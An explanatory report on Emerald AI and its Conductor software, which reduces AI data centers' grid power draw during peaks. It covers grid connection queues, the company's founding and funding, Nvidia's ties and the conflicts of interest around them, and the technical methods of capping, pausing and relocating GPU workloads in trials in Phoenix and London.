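# Emerald AI: the company, its software and its trials of power-flexible data centers

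## What problem is Emerald AI trying to solve?

Varun Sivaram founded Emerald AI, a software company in Washington, D.C., in late 2024. The company sells Conductor, a program that reduces the power an AI data center draws from the grid when the grid is under strain. Conductor slows, pauses or moves computing work, and it can also use batteries or generators at the site. In return, the data center's operator hopes to get a larger or earlier grid connection than the utility would otherwise offer.

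### Why data centers wait for power

A grid has to meet the year's highest demand, which lasts only a few hours and comes on hot afternoons in Texas and winter evenings in Great Britain. Utilities size power plants, lines and substations for those hours, so much of the equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. In an August 2026 interview on Volts, an energy podcast, Sivaram said the American grid runs at about half its capacity.

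When a large customer applies for a connection, planners therefore want to know how much it will add to the peak. They normally assume that a data center will add all the power it has requested, and they call such a customer a firm load. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a white paper on a trial in London, defines a firm load as a customer whose connection can supply full capacity at any time, including during system stress and the standard failures that planners test for, such as the sudden loss of a large power plant. The white paper is by Emerald AI, the American research body EPRI (Electric Power Research Institute), the British transmission company National Grid and the cloud computing company Nebius. According to the white paper, planners have a statutory duty to assume that a data center will add all the power it has requested. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by Williams,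 Colangelo and colleagues, most of them Emerald AI staff, describes this assumption as typical practice elsewhere too.

This assumption causes delays when the network cannot carry everyone's peak demand plus the new data center at full power, because someone has to expand the network before the data center can connect. New high-voltage lines and substations need planning approval, environmental assessments and equipment from specialist suppliers, and the parties often argue over who should pay. That work takes years, whereas a developer that already has the money and chips can be ready in months.

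A surplus of electricity in the wider region may not help a new data center. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review from the University of Alberta, notes that the power deliverable at one spot also depends on the limits of nearby transmission lines, the availability of transformers and the local network's ability to hold its voltage steady. New power plants and storage projects also have to wait to connect. At the end of 2025, projects with about 1,312 gigawatts (GW) of generation and 749 GW of storage were seeking a transmission connection in the United States. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

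Estimates of how long a data center must wait for a grid connection vary. When the company launched in July 2025, Sivaram spoke of five to 10 years in Axios' *Nvidia stakes new startup that flips script on data center power*. *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*, from the British technology trade association techUK, gives a figure of up to eight years. Sivaram and techUK both want faster connections, and their figures describe the long waits rather than the average one.

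### How long the queues are, and how real

Contracted demand in Great Britain's grid connection queue tripled from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. About 315 data center projects account for around 73 GW of that demand. Great Britain's peak electricity demand in 2025 was 45 GW.

Texas has seen steeper growth. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, had 63 GW of large customers in its queue at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told a state Senate committee in *ERCOT Update* (2026) that the total was about 474 GW by June 2026, some 90% of it data centers. As of that June, the Texas grid's record demand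 was about 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. The British and Texan totals are not quite comparable, because the British total covers signed contracts and the Texan total covers requests.

Nobody expects all of the requested capacity to be built. ERCOT's forecasts that take the requests at face value imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT itself calls these forecasts wrong, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). In Britain, Ofgem says developers join the queue without a credible customer for the site, or without planning permission or finance, because a place costs little to get and keep. Their projects tie up capacity and delay viable ones. Ofgem has proposed a deposit of roughly £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centers above 40 MW, which developers would forfeit if they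 dropped out.

Texas grid operator ERCOT also now intends to study large users' connection requests in batches instead of one at a time. Of the requests pending in late July 2026, about 205 GW qualified for the first batch, while another 274 GW lacked the necessary earlier study. A project accepted into a batch may still receive only part of the power it wants or have to wait for a later batch, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that the process stalled in August 2026 while ERCOT, at Governor Greg Abbott's request, audited the data centers in the queue. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December.

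Emerald AI's software cannot fix the part of the backlog made up of projects that no one will build. Deposits and audits can clear those out, but they don't create room on the grid at peak demand. The 205 GW that qualified in Texas is more than twice the state's record demand, so the shortage at the peak looks real even after a heavy discount to the backlog.

### What changes if the load can move

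A developer might want to connect a 20 MW data center to a small grid that has 100 MW of capacity and a summer peak of 90 MW. If the data center needs its full 20 MW at all times, the peak would rise to 110 MW, so the utility would have to add at least 10 MW of capacity before connecting it. If the data center can drop to 10 MW during peak hours, the peak would be 100 MW, and the utility could connect it without adding capacity.

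The data center would have to give up the full 10 MW only when the other customers' demand reached 90 MW. It can use whatever capacity they leave, so it can run at its full 20 MW until their demand passes 80 MW, and at 85 MW it must give up 5 MW. Suppose their demand exceeds 80 MW for 50 hours a year. Even if the data center halved its power for all 50 hours, it would lose 500 megawatt-hours of the 175,200 it could otherwise use in the year, about 0.3%. Sivaram often cites an estimate, based on similar reasoning at a national scale, that the existing US grid could take on some 100 GW of flexible data centers.

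The example is optimistic in some respects. It leaves no reserve for a broken line or a failed power plant, and if the other customers' peak grows to 93 MW, the data center will have to drop to 7 MW. It also depends entirely on the data center reducing its power use as promised. If it stays at 20 MW on the hottest afternoon, the grid will be 10 MW short and the operator will have to cut off other customers. This is why the London white paper says planners can count on flexible behavior only if it is as "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable" as a piece of infrastructure.

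On Volts, Sivaram gave the example of an existing data center that has 50 MW and asks for 75 MW. The utility says the extra 25 MW will take 10 years. If the owner agrees to be flexible with the additional power, the utility can grant it immediately because it doesn't have to build anything.

Utilities have long paid customers to use less power when the grid is strained, a practice called demand response. A temporary cut in a customer's power use is called a curtailment. For factories, curtailment has often meant stopping a production line or disconnecting altogether, which suits data centers badly. The payments are also a weak incentive. Sivaram concedes that they are "far less lucrative" than access to power that a data center could not otherwise get, and that few AI companies are currently trying to save on electricity. Emerald AI therefore presents its software to customers mainly as a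 way to get connected to the grid.

In the broad sense that fits Emerald AI's business, a flexible load is any customer that can reduce its draw from the grid when asked, by a stated amount and for a stated time. British planners use the term more narrowly and distinguish flexible customers from non-firm ones. A non-firm customer connects sooner because it accepts that the network may cut its supply, if necessary to zero and usually without payment. A flexible customer is paid for measured reductions, under terms that set how quickly it must respond, how much it must cut, for how long and how many times a year. Sivaram's 75 MW data center has features of both, since it makes a defined reduction but its reward is a grid connection.

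### Three ways to flex

Sivaram describes three ways of doing this. Temporal flexibility changes when the work happens, or how fast. An operator can slow the AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs), assign fewer of them to a job, or save a job's progress and pause it until the peak has passed. Spatial flexibility changes where the work happens. A question to a chatbot can go to a data center hundreds of miles away, on a grid with power to spare, and the answer may still arrive quickly enough that the user notices no difference. Resource flexibility leaves the computing unchanged and uses an on-site battery or generator to supply some of the power instead of the grid.

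In the small grid above, the 10 MW reduction might consist of 4 MW from slower jobs, 3 MW from work sent elsewhere and 3 MW from a battery. The slowed jobs would finish late. The work sent elsewhere would still use electricity, so moving it helps only if the other grid is under less strain. The battery would need to hold 12 megawatt-hours to cover a four-hour peak, and it would have to recharge afterward. Sivaram argues for combining all three, and Conductor's task is to choose the mix.

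A data center's flexibility depends on what it is computing. AI work falls broadly into training, which builds or adjusts a model, and inference, which uses the finished model to answer requests. Fine-tuning, a shorter kind of training that adapts an existing model to a task, can usually run later or more slowly, as can large batches of inference when nobody is waiting for the results. A live chatbot can't be paused, though its requests can sometimes be handled elsewhere. The largest training runs are also poor candidates for flexibility, as Sivaram acknowledges, because they need a large number of chips to stay synchronized, often across several sites.

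Mughees and colleagues are more cautious than the company about both ends of this range. They write that, over the hours that matter to a grid planner, a big training run resembles a large and fairly firm industrial load, since it holds thousands of chips near full power for days or months. They regard live inference as effectively impossible to schedule around the grid, because an operator generally cannot defer a request without missing the promised response time. The remaining flexibility comes from the jobs in between and from whatever load an operator can move to another site or cover with a battery. A data center full of fine-tuning and batch jobs could easily make the 10 MW cut, while one that rented all its chips to a single large training run might have to rely on batteries.

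### What researchers knew before 2025

Most of the techniques Emerald AI uses are older than the company. Researchers had worked on delaying non-urgent computing to avoid peaks, on sending it to regions with cheaper or cleaner electricity, and on slowing the batch jobs of scientific supercomputers during grid emergencies. In practice, Google had been shifting non-urgent tasks in its own data centers, such as video processing, since 2020 toward hours when the local grid had more low-carbon electricity. Google did this to reduce emissions, which is less demanding than meeting a utility's order to shed a given number of megawatts by a given minute.

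Some earlier work had also dealt with AI hardware. Training software could already save a checkpoint, a stored state from which an interrupted job can resume, and GPUs had controls that limit their power draw. Researchers had found that tuning those limits together with a training job's settings could save a good deal of energy without making the model less accurate.

According to Williams and colleagues, earlier work had not shown GPUs following a grid's instructions in real time. Most studies had used ordinary processors (CPUs), and many promising results came from simulations or limited deployments. The company has an obvious interest in describing the gap that way, but the Alberta review finds a similar one. Power engineers commonly modeled a large data center as a constant or slowly changing load, while computer scientists studied speed and energy efficiency, often without modeling the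 limits of the transmission lines that supplied it.

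## Who founded and funded Emerald AI, and what is Nvidia's role?

Before founding Emerald AI, Varun Sivaram worked mostly on producing electricity and very little on how customers use it. He grew up in Silicon Valley, studied engineering and international relations at Stanford, and earned a doctorate in physics at Oxford. In *Can AI help save the grid?*, an interview on the podcast With Great Power, he says a fellow student in his laboratory accidentally discovered a remarkably efficient solar material. Solar startups were struggling when he left Oxford in 2012, so he went into policy. He led the energy and climate program at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, and wrote a book on solar power.

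Later he spent two years as chief technology officer of ReNew Power, a large Indian producer of clean energy. In 2021 he joined the Biden administration, where he advised John Kerry, the president's climate envoy, on clean energy diplomacy. His last job before Emerald AI was chief strategy and innovation officer at Ørsted, the Danish offshore wind company.

### Why Sivaram started a software company

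In *Data centers can be good citizens*, an article for Fortune, Sivaram (2026) traces the company to a conversation in about September 2024 with the president of a large public power utility, whom he does not name. Sivaram asked what worried the president about the data centers applying to connect. The president said that they all wanted electricity at once, on an expensive grid overbuilt to guarantee power around the clock, and that utilities and communities had to serve as "foot soldiers" of the AI buildout. Sivaram thought the data centers could take on some of that role themselves.

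Sivaram traces the idea further back in other interviews. He told Blum (2026), in *Emerald AI and Nvidia aim to offer the fast pass*, that he had noticed AI demand outpacing power plant construction while he was still at a renewable energy developer. "I realized we couldn't build our way out of this," he said. His 2018 book on solar had already covered Microsoft's work on moving computing between sites to follow clean energy. In MCJ's *Turning AI Data Centers Into Grid Allies with Emerald AI* (2026), another podcast interview, he recalls throwing away half a chapter on data centers that would follow the sun. The accounts are compatible, though the neatest is the one he wrote in Fortune for the launch of an industry alliance.

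Sivaram chose software deliberately. In 2017 he co-published a report arguing that venture capital is a poor fit for energy companies that need a lot of equipment, because they take so long to make a profit. In Axios' *Cleantech veteran hopes to "turn AI energy crisis on its head"* (2025), he says that almost all the clean technology companies that made money for their investors were software companies. The same article dates the founding of Emerald AI to November 2024. *Emerald AI raises $22.7M, new SEC filing reports* (Janney, 2026) gives 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Sivaram's career, since he joined the government in 2021 and Ørsted after that.

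Sivaram calls Radical Ventures, the venture capital firm that first funded Emerald AI, a co-founder. For a time he also remained a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Companies like OpenAI are sucking up power at a historic rate*, Colvin (2025) first quotes him as a senior fellow, on why the grid can't meet OpenAI's planned demand in time, and then introduces him as the founder of a company that sells a solution.

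### The people who run it

Emerald AI's chief scientist is Ayse Coskun, a Boston University professor who specializes in adjusting the power use of data centers to suit the grid. According to DCVC, a venture capital firm that invested in the company, she led the team that reported its first trial, in Phoenix, in the journal *Nature Energy*.

The other senior managers come from cloud computing, business software and home solar power, according to a June 2026 presentation by Emerald AI. Shayan Sengupta, the head of engineering, led more than 50 engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Mansi Shah, the head of product, was a chief technologist at the software company VMware. Aroon Vijaykar, the chief commercial officer, worked at Sunrun, which installs solar panels and batteries in homes. He worked partly on virtual power plants, which coordinate many small batteries and solar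 systems so that a utility can use them as a single plant. Emerald AI's product is similar, but its customers are a few very large users of power instead of thousands of households.

Michael Panfil heads legal and policy work, which is important because Emerald AI's product is worth much more if utilities and regulators agree to connect flexible customers sooner. Sivaram concedes that the company has to be good at several things at once. It must understand how AI jobs run on Nvidia's chips and persuade utilities that it understands their obligations.

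### Four rounds in 14 months

Emerald AI has announced four funding rounds since July 2025. The first three were seed rounds, which startups raise while still proving that a product works. The fourth was a Series A, normally the first large round after seed funding.

| Announced | Round | Sum | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed | $24.5 million | Radical Ventures | Not published |
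| October 2025 | Seed extension | $18 million | Radical Ventures and Lowercarbon Capital | Not published |
| March 2026 | Second seed extension | $25 million | Energy Impact Partners | About $250 million, as Axios reported |
| August 2026 | Series A | $150 million | Energize Capital and DCVC | $1.05 billion |

Axios' *Scoop* reports that Radical Ventures and Lowercarbon Capital co-led the October round, while The American Bazaar names only Lowercarbon as the lead. The March 2026 valuation also comes from Axios, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the offer. Emerald AI and Energy Impact Partners declined to comment. The valuation was "post-money", meaning it included the new investment, so the $25 million would have bought about 10% of the company.

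Five months later, the valuation had roughly quadrupled to $1.05 billion. If that figure also includes the new money, the Series A investors received about 14% of the company. They were paying mostly for what the company might do. The five trials it had completed by then used 736 GPUs in total, and the London trial's 96 GPUs drew only about 130 kilowatts. Emerald AI had a commercial deployment in California by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026). But its largest project, a site in Manassas, Virginia, with about 25,000 GPUs, had not opened yet.

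Filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, confirm part of these sums. A filing on February 20, 2026, showed about $22.7 million from 20 investors, which was probably most of the round that Emerald AI announced on March 31. The company declined to comment on that too. The Next Web's *Emerald AI raises $150mn at a $1.05bn valuation* reports that another filing, on August 3, recorded $90,229,639 sold toward a planned $150 million. So the company had sold about 60% of the Series A three weeks before it announced the full amount on August 25. The August filing did not include the valuation or name the lead investors.

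The four rounds add up to $217.5 million, but reports of the Series A put the total at "more than $220 million" without explaining the difference. The earlier totals match the announced rounds, with Axios counting $42.5 million before the March round and Blum counting $68 million after it. The discrepancy first appears in August. Emerald AI may have raised a few million dollars outside the announced rounds, or the Series A may have come to slightly more than $150 million.

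The $220 million that The Next Web and SiliconANGLE report includes the new $150 million Series A, so adding the two figures would count that round twice.

The company planned to use the October money to prepare Conductor for commercial use and run more pilots in North America and Britain. The Series A is for commercial deployments worldwide. John Tough, managing partner of Energize Capital, will join the board, according to *Emerald AI Closed a $150 Million Series A* (2026), an article on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net. Sivaram told Axios in late 2025 that he was in no hurry to sell the company or take it public.

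### What the backers have in common

Most of Emerald AI's corporate investors would do more business if data centers could connect to the grid sooner. Mercom India's *Emerald AI Raises $150 Million Series A Funding at $1.05 Billion Valuation* has the longest list of them, including Nvidia, Samsung Ventures and Salesforce Ventures from the computing industry. Siemens and GE Vernova, which make electrical and power plant equipment, also invested in August, and InforCapital lists another manufacturer, Eaton, among the backers of the March round. Flexible data centers might let a utility put off buying some of that equipment, but each new data center needs plenty of its own.

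The power companies have a more direct interest. RWE of Germany and the venture arm of JERA, a Japanese power producer, joined the Series A. For a producer, a flexible data center is a large new customer that existing plants can serve nearly all year. Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Emerald AI!* (2025) also lists National Grid, which took part in the London trial, as an investor. Utilities also back Energy Impact Partners, so some hold an indirect interest through its fund.

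Two investors are Saudi: Aramco Ventures, which belongs to the state-controlled oil company, and the Olayan Group, a private conglomerate. In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the CIA and other American intelligence agencies, joined in March 2026. Its investment is consistent with Emerald AI's promotion of faster grid connections as a way for the United States to stay ahead of China in AI.

In its launch announcement, Emerald AI (2025) listed individual investors including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer; the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li; and the venture capitalist John Doerr. Kerry, Sivaram's former boss, also invested, as did Malcolm Turnbull, a former prime minister of Australia, and Chase Lochmiller, who runs Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centers.

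Such a list shows that well-informed people think the business could succeed, but it is weaker evidence that the software works as well as the company claims. An investor can make money on a one-in-five chance if the payoff is large enough, while a utility that relies on a data center to reduce its power use needs that to happen nearly every time.

### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has invested in all four rounds, beginning with the seed round through its venture capital arm, NVentures. Emerald AI also belongs to Nvidia Inception, a program for startups. None of the funding announcements gives the size of Nvidia's stake.

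Nvidia also chairs Emerald AI's strategic advisory board. The board began in March 2026 with representatives of seven Fortune 500 companies. By August it had members from 12 companies in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, and all 12 were investors. They work with Emerald AI to build its software into their own products. Advisory boards don't normally vote on how a company is run, so chairing this one probably gives Nvidia influence over the product but not control of the business.

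Every chip in Emerald AI's five completed trials came from Nvidia. The company's presentation lists 256 A100s in Phoenix, 80 H100s in Chicago, 96 B300s in London, 160 H100s across Illinois and Virginia, and 144 GB300s in Oregon. These span several generations, which is evidence that the software doesn't depend on one chip model. But the results are less informative for data centers that use Google's own AI chips or those of Nvidia's rival AMD, because another maker's chips may respond differently when Conductor slows them.

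### Nvidia as sales partner, host and ally

Nvidia also helps Emerald AI find customers. Many smaller cloud companies rent out Nvidia's chips, and Sivaram told With Great Power that Nvidia and Emerald AI go "hand in hand" to those that need power. They offer these companies a way to "skip the line" for a grid connection by working with Emerald AI.

Nvidia and Emerald AI have also approached the power industry together. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the two were working with AES, Constellation, Invenergy, NextEra Energy, Nscale Energy & Power and Vistra on flexible AI data centers. Later that year Baglino, Troy and colleagues, including Sivaram, wrote an opinion piece for Utility Dive, a trade publication. Vlad Troy is Nvidia's vice president of AI infrastructure. They argued that AI data centers should stay connected through brief faults on the grid, reduce their demand when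 the grid is strained, and help bring new power plants and lines into service. They asked regulators to give faster connections to facilities that do this, and described a design that their four companies "can offer together". The article discloses each author's employer at the top.

In Manassas, Nvidia will be something like a customer of Emerald AI, whose software will run at Nvidia's research center for its Vera Rubin chips. The research center is inside a data center owned by the developer Digital Realty. A coalition led by Nvidia announced the site in October 2025, and Axios described it at the time as the software's first commercial deployment. Nvidia also buys electricity from Silicon Valley Power, the utility in Santa Clara, California, that runs a program with Emerald AI for connecting flexible data centers.

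Nvidia has played a smaller part in reporting the trials. Emerald AI named it as a partner in the Phoenix trial, and on the day of the launch Nvidia publicized the startup on its own site in *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*, a post by Marc Spieler, who runs its global energy business. Nvidia did not co-write the London white paper.

In September 2026, Nvidia co-founded the AI Energy Management Alliance with Emerald AI and Google to campaign for faster connections for flexible data centers. In *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, published on Nvidia's site, Parker (2026) writes that power has become "a defining constraint" on the growth of American AI infrastructure.

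### What Nvidia gains if the software works

Nvidia probably stands to gain more from selling GPUs to flexible data centers than from its shares in Emerald AI. The Manassas site will have about 25,000 GPUs on 96 MW, or around 260 per megawatt. At that ratio, the extra 25 MW in Sivaram's example on Volts would power about 6,500 GPUs. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia would take in about $195 million, nearly as much as Emerald AI has raised from all its investors.

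This overstates the gain if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. When factories can't make enough chips, each one goes to a customer who already has power, so connecting one site sooner mostly changes where the chips go. It adds to Nvidia's total sales only when customers would buy more chips if they had the electricity to run them. Parker and Tough both say that power is now the main limit, and Tough adds that chips no longer are. They may well be right, though both have a financial interest in the claim.

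"We want NVIDIA to sell trillions of dollars more GPUs," Sivaram said on the MCJ podcast, adding that he wanted data center developers and cloud companies to make more money as well. In the same interview, he said that an hour of idle GPU time costs about a hundred times as much as the electricity it saves. Whoever owns or rents the chips bears that loss. Nvidia has usually been paid by then, so it can profit from data centers connecting to the grid sooner without bearing much of the cost of the slowdowns that make this possible.

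A public failure would still hurt Nvidia. If flexible data centers failed to reduce their power use when a utility instructed them to on a hot afternoon, regulators might become warier of connecting any data center, and Nvidia's sales would suffer. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want software that works, but it would also benefit if utilities overestimated how much power a data center can cut, as long as no emergency exposed the error.

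### How far the ties reach into the evidence

Several participants in the trials and related research, including Nvidia, have ties to Emerald AI. Some are investors and others are advisers, who may or may not hold shares.

| Participant | Tie to Emerald AI | Part in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Investor since July 2025; chairs the advisory board | Made the chips in all five trials; partner in Phoenix |
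| National Grid | Investor, according to Salesforce Ventures | Sent power-cut instructions in London; co-wrote the white paper |
| Salt River Project, an Arizona utility | Its president, David Rousseau, is an adviser | Local utility in the Phoenix trial |
| Databricks, a data and AI company | Its chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, is an investor | Helped choose the jobs in Phoenix and set their priorities |
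| Amperon, a forecasting company | Its chief executive, Sean Kelly, is an adviser | Forecast the grid's peaks for the Phoenix trial |
| Tyler Norris of Duke University | Adviser | Lead author of the study behind the 100 GW estimate |

Norris's tie was public from the start. Axios mentioned it in its report on the company's launch, a few months after the Duke study came out. On the MCJ podcast, Sivaram described the roles of Databricks and Amperon in the Phoenix trial, and the company's presentation names Rousseau and Frankle. None of this suggests that anyone falsified a result. Few people know both AI and power grids, so a startup in this field has good reason to recruit them.

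The ties matter little for a meter reading that shows a cluster's power fell by 25%, provided that someone else can check the meter. They matter more for the choice of jobs, which leaves much more room for judgment. A team can make the reduction easier by filling the cluster with work that can wait, and still report its measurements honestly. A company can also decide which trials to run and which results to publicize.

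As utilities, National Grid and Salt River Project have a reason not to overstate how well the software works, because they would have to deal with the shortage if a data center failed to reduce its power. That risk probably matters more to them than any shares they or their executives hold. National Grid's part in the London trial is therefore reassuring, especially since it chose when to send its instructions and gave no warning. Norris's work is harder to judge this way because it estimates what a national power grid could absorb, and it depends on assumptions that no single trial can test.

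EPRI is the most useful check on the company's own reporting, since it oversaw most of the trials and is not on any of the investor lists. Oracle, which ran the Phoenix data center, and Nebius, which ran the London one, aren't on the lists either, but they sell computing and need power for it, so they too would gain from faster grid connections. The most persuasive evidence would be meter readings, including those from failures, published by a utility that had many times asked a flexible data center full of paying customers' work to cut its power use.

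Some of the friendliest interviews need to be read with similar care. Shayle Kann interviewed Sivaram on Latitude Media's podcast Catalyst. Kann leads early-stage investing at Energy Impact Partners and was the firm's lead partner on the March 2026 round. He introduces Sivaram as a friend and states his own job at the start of the episode.

Nvidia describes its support for Emerald AI as ordinary business. "We're an ecosystem company. We go to market through partners," Spieler told Blum, adding that Nvidia would support anyone with the right idea and the ability to carry it out. Nvidia is evidently willing to fund more than one way around the power shortage. On the day Emerald AI announced its March round, ThinkLabs, which Nvidia also backs, announced $28 million for software that speeds up grid studies.

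Sivaram answers doubts about the results by pointing to outside review. He stresses that *Nature Energy* published the Phoenix trial after peer review. On the MCJ podcast in February 2026, he said that a trial that moved work between Virginia and Chicago had succeeded, but that he would not share the results until EPRI had validated them.

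## How does the Conductor software lower a data center's power use?

A utility triggers Conductor by sending a dispatch event, a single instruction to cut power by a stated amount for a stated time. The software converts this instruction into commands for AI jobs, chips and on-site batteries. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public description of this process, in an account of the Phoenix trial written mostly by Emerald AI staff. Emerald AI has since changed how the software gets information about jobs and measures power, but the basic sequence is the same.

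The Phoenix cluster had 256 GPUs in 32 servers, or nodes. Suppose it was drawing 80 kilowatts (kW), or 2.5 kW per node, and the utility asked it to use 25% less for three hours on a hot afternoon. Conductor would have to cut the cluster's power use by 20 kW without slowing any job more than its owner had agreed to.

### The utility's instruction

In London, National Grid and EPRI entered their instructions in an online portal that Emerald AI had built. Each instruction specified the notice period, the size of the cut, its duration, and how quickly the cluster had to ramp down and back up. For example, the utility might tell the cluster to start reducing power at 4 p.m., reach 60 kW by 4:15, stay there until 7:15 and return to normal by 7:30.

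A utility can state the cut as a percentage or give a fixed target in kilowatts. A percentage needs a baseline, which in Phoenix was the cluster's average load. Suppose the baseline is 80 kW and the target is 60 kW, but several jobs happen to finish at 3:55 and the load drops to 70 kW. The cluster then has to shed only another 10 kW, so half of the apparent 20 kW reduction would have happened anyway.

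The Phoenix trial had no direct link of this kind, and the team scheduled its tests for the hours of forecast peak demand. In a presentation that August, Emerald AI (2025) still described a full data link to the utility as something for future trials. The same presentation shows Conductor making a computing cluster's power use follow a signal that changes every four seconds. The signal came from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, which uses such signals to correct small imbalances between supply and demand.

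Emerald AI wants utilities to be able to ignore what is inside a data center. Sivaram said on Volts that a data center running Conductor should look like a battery or a controllable generator to a grid operator. By June 2026, Emerald AI was also offering utilities and grid operators a way to send instructions to flexible data centers and monitor them.

### How much slowdown each job can take

Conductor needs information about which jobs it may slow and by how much. In Phoenix, every job was labeled with one of four flexibility tiers. Flex 0 allowed no loss of performance, Flex 1 up to 10%, Flex 2 up to 25% and Flex 3 up to 50%. The percentages apply to a job's average throughput over three to six hours. Throughput is the work the job completes per second, measured in units such as training steps or tokens (the word fragments a language model processes).

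Because the limit is an average, a Flex 1 job could stop completely for 36 minutes in a six-hour window and still meet it. That would be fine for a program summarizing a million documents overnight, but not for a chatbot. The Phoenix team therefore put live services in Flex 0 and gave looser labels to some of the inference that nobody was waiting for.

Labeling was practical in Phoenix because the team and its partners had also chosen the jobs. Williams and colleagues explain that in London, Conductor sorted jobs into tiers using their existing priorities in SLURM, a widely used program that queues jobs on shared computers. Customers then don't have to label everything again, but a priority shows only which job should go first, and a low-priority job may still have a deadline the next morning.

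In commercial deployments, customers label their own jobs, according to Sivaram. Jobs differ in which changes they can tolerate, so a single scale from rigid to flexible isn't enough. A benchmark run may be able to wait, but slowing the chips would spoil its measurement of performance. A chatbot's requests may be able to go to another site, unless the customer requires the data to stay in a particular place. A component that Emerald AI calls the "normalizer" translates these constraints into actions that Conductor may take, and the company's AI agents carry them out.

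Customers don't always have to provide labels. When Emerald AI launched, Spieler wrote that its AI agents could also predict a job's flexibility. This would save customers work, but an agent may misjudge a job that looks ordinary but has to finish before a product launch the next day.

Customers also need a reason to label their work as flexible. If Flex 3 costs the same as Flex 0, they have an incentive to label all of it Flex 0, which would leave the data center with nothing to slow when the utility tells it to use less power. Colangelo and colleagues suggest offering lower prices or better access to chips to customers who choose a flexible tier. Whoever signs the contract with the utility will probably have to pay for those rewards.

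### Slowing, pausing and shrinking jobs

The gentlest way to reduce power is a power cap, which limits the watts a GPU may draw. The chip stays under the limit mainly by lowering its voltage and clock speed, so it keeps working but more slowly. An operator can adjust the cap in small steps, and applying it takes very little time or computing.

Colangelo and colleagues found that capping the A100 chips in Phoenix near their typical maximum of 400 watts had little effect on throughput, but lower caps reduced it progressively more. The number of GPUs working on a job made little difference, but pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, slowed more under mid-range caps than fine-tuning or inference did.

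An academic test suggests that the chips themselves can respond much faster than most grid events require. In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) measured the delay between a simulated grid signal and the change in power on three older Nvidia V100 chips. The researchers, from the Swiss technical university EPFL, used their own software. The typical delay was about 97 milliseconds. They sent emergency commands along a separate fast path because their ordinary Python software sometimes took more than 250 milliseconds. Either delay would be short enough for a utility that allows 15 minutes.

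Pausing a job saves more power at once. Conductor signals the training software to save a checkpoint, the job stops, and its GPUs go idle. Idle GPUs still use some electricity. Constantinescu and Atienza estimated that an idle V100 draws 39 watts, or 13% of its 300-watt limit. A paused job also loses the time needed to save its state and load it again. Colangelo and colleagues treat that loss as negligible because training jobs often run for days or weeks and grid events are rare.

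Conductor can also give a job fewer GPUs. A training job on eight nodes might save a checkpoint and restart on four, where it would run at roughly half the speed while the other four nodes sat idle. This keeps every job moving, which may suit a customer who wants steady progress. However, it interrupts the job as a pause does, and some jobs need a minimum number of chips to fit the model in memory.

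### Moving requests and using batteries

In the trial that moved live inference between Virginia and Chicago, Emerald AI ran the same language model at both sites behind a load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests. Conductor limited the power of the Virginia GPUs and could also take some out of service, which slowed the site's responses. The load balancer detected the delay and sent more of the traffic to Chicago, so Conductor did not have to select individual requests to move.

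Moving live requests to a second site works only if that site already has a copy of the model and enough spare GPUs. Keeping GPUs idle for this purpose is expensive. If the second site is usually busy too, the operator may have to slow batch jobs there to make room.

In the 80 kW example, if a battery supplied 5 kW for three hours, Conductor would need to cut the jobs' power use by 15 kW instead of 20 kW. The software has to track how much energy the battery holds, how quickly it can discharge and how much wear it can take. It also has to choose when to recharge the battery, because recharging at 7:16 p.m. would put some of the load back on the grid.

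Emerald AI relies partly on its corporate investors for this equipment. Siemens has software that controls batteries and small on-site power networks, and Eaton makes the backup systems that keep servers running during a power failure. Conductor is supposed to coordinate these systems with the computing jobs. The Phoenix trial used no batteries, so its results are evidence only of what Conductor can do by managing the jobs.

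### Predicting what each option will do

Conductor can cut the 20 kW in many ways, and a bad choice could miss the target or slow a job too much. A second program, the Emerald Simulator, estimates how each option would affect the cluster's power use and the speed of every job. It then recommends a plan that should meet the utility's target while keeping each job within its tier.

For Phoenix, the team measured every job in advance to estimate how its speed changed with power. Averaged over the experiments, the Simulator's power predictions had a root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, of 4.52% of the cluster's average power. For an 80 kW cluster, that would be about 3.6 kW, nearly a fifth of the 20 kW cut. This is accurate enough for choosing a plan, but a utility needs more certainty, so Conductor also has to leave a margin or correct its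 plan while running.

Measuring every job beforehand would be impractical in a commercial cloud, where customers submit new work all day without describing it. The London trial came closer to those conditions because the scheduler picked jobs at random and started them whenever GPUs became free, sometimes several times an hour, and Conductor had no advance information about them.

The software learned while it was running. It recorded how each type of job responded to power caps and pauses, and built a library of what Emerald AI calls power signatures. If the first fine-tuning job of a certain type used 15% less power under a given cap, for example, Conductor could predict a similar reduction for the next one. A signature lets it start close to the right setting rather than find it by repeatedly making changes and reading the meter. The method probably works best when customers run similar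 jobs repeatedly, and less well for an unusual job that starts during an emergency.

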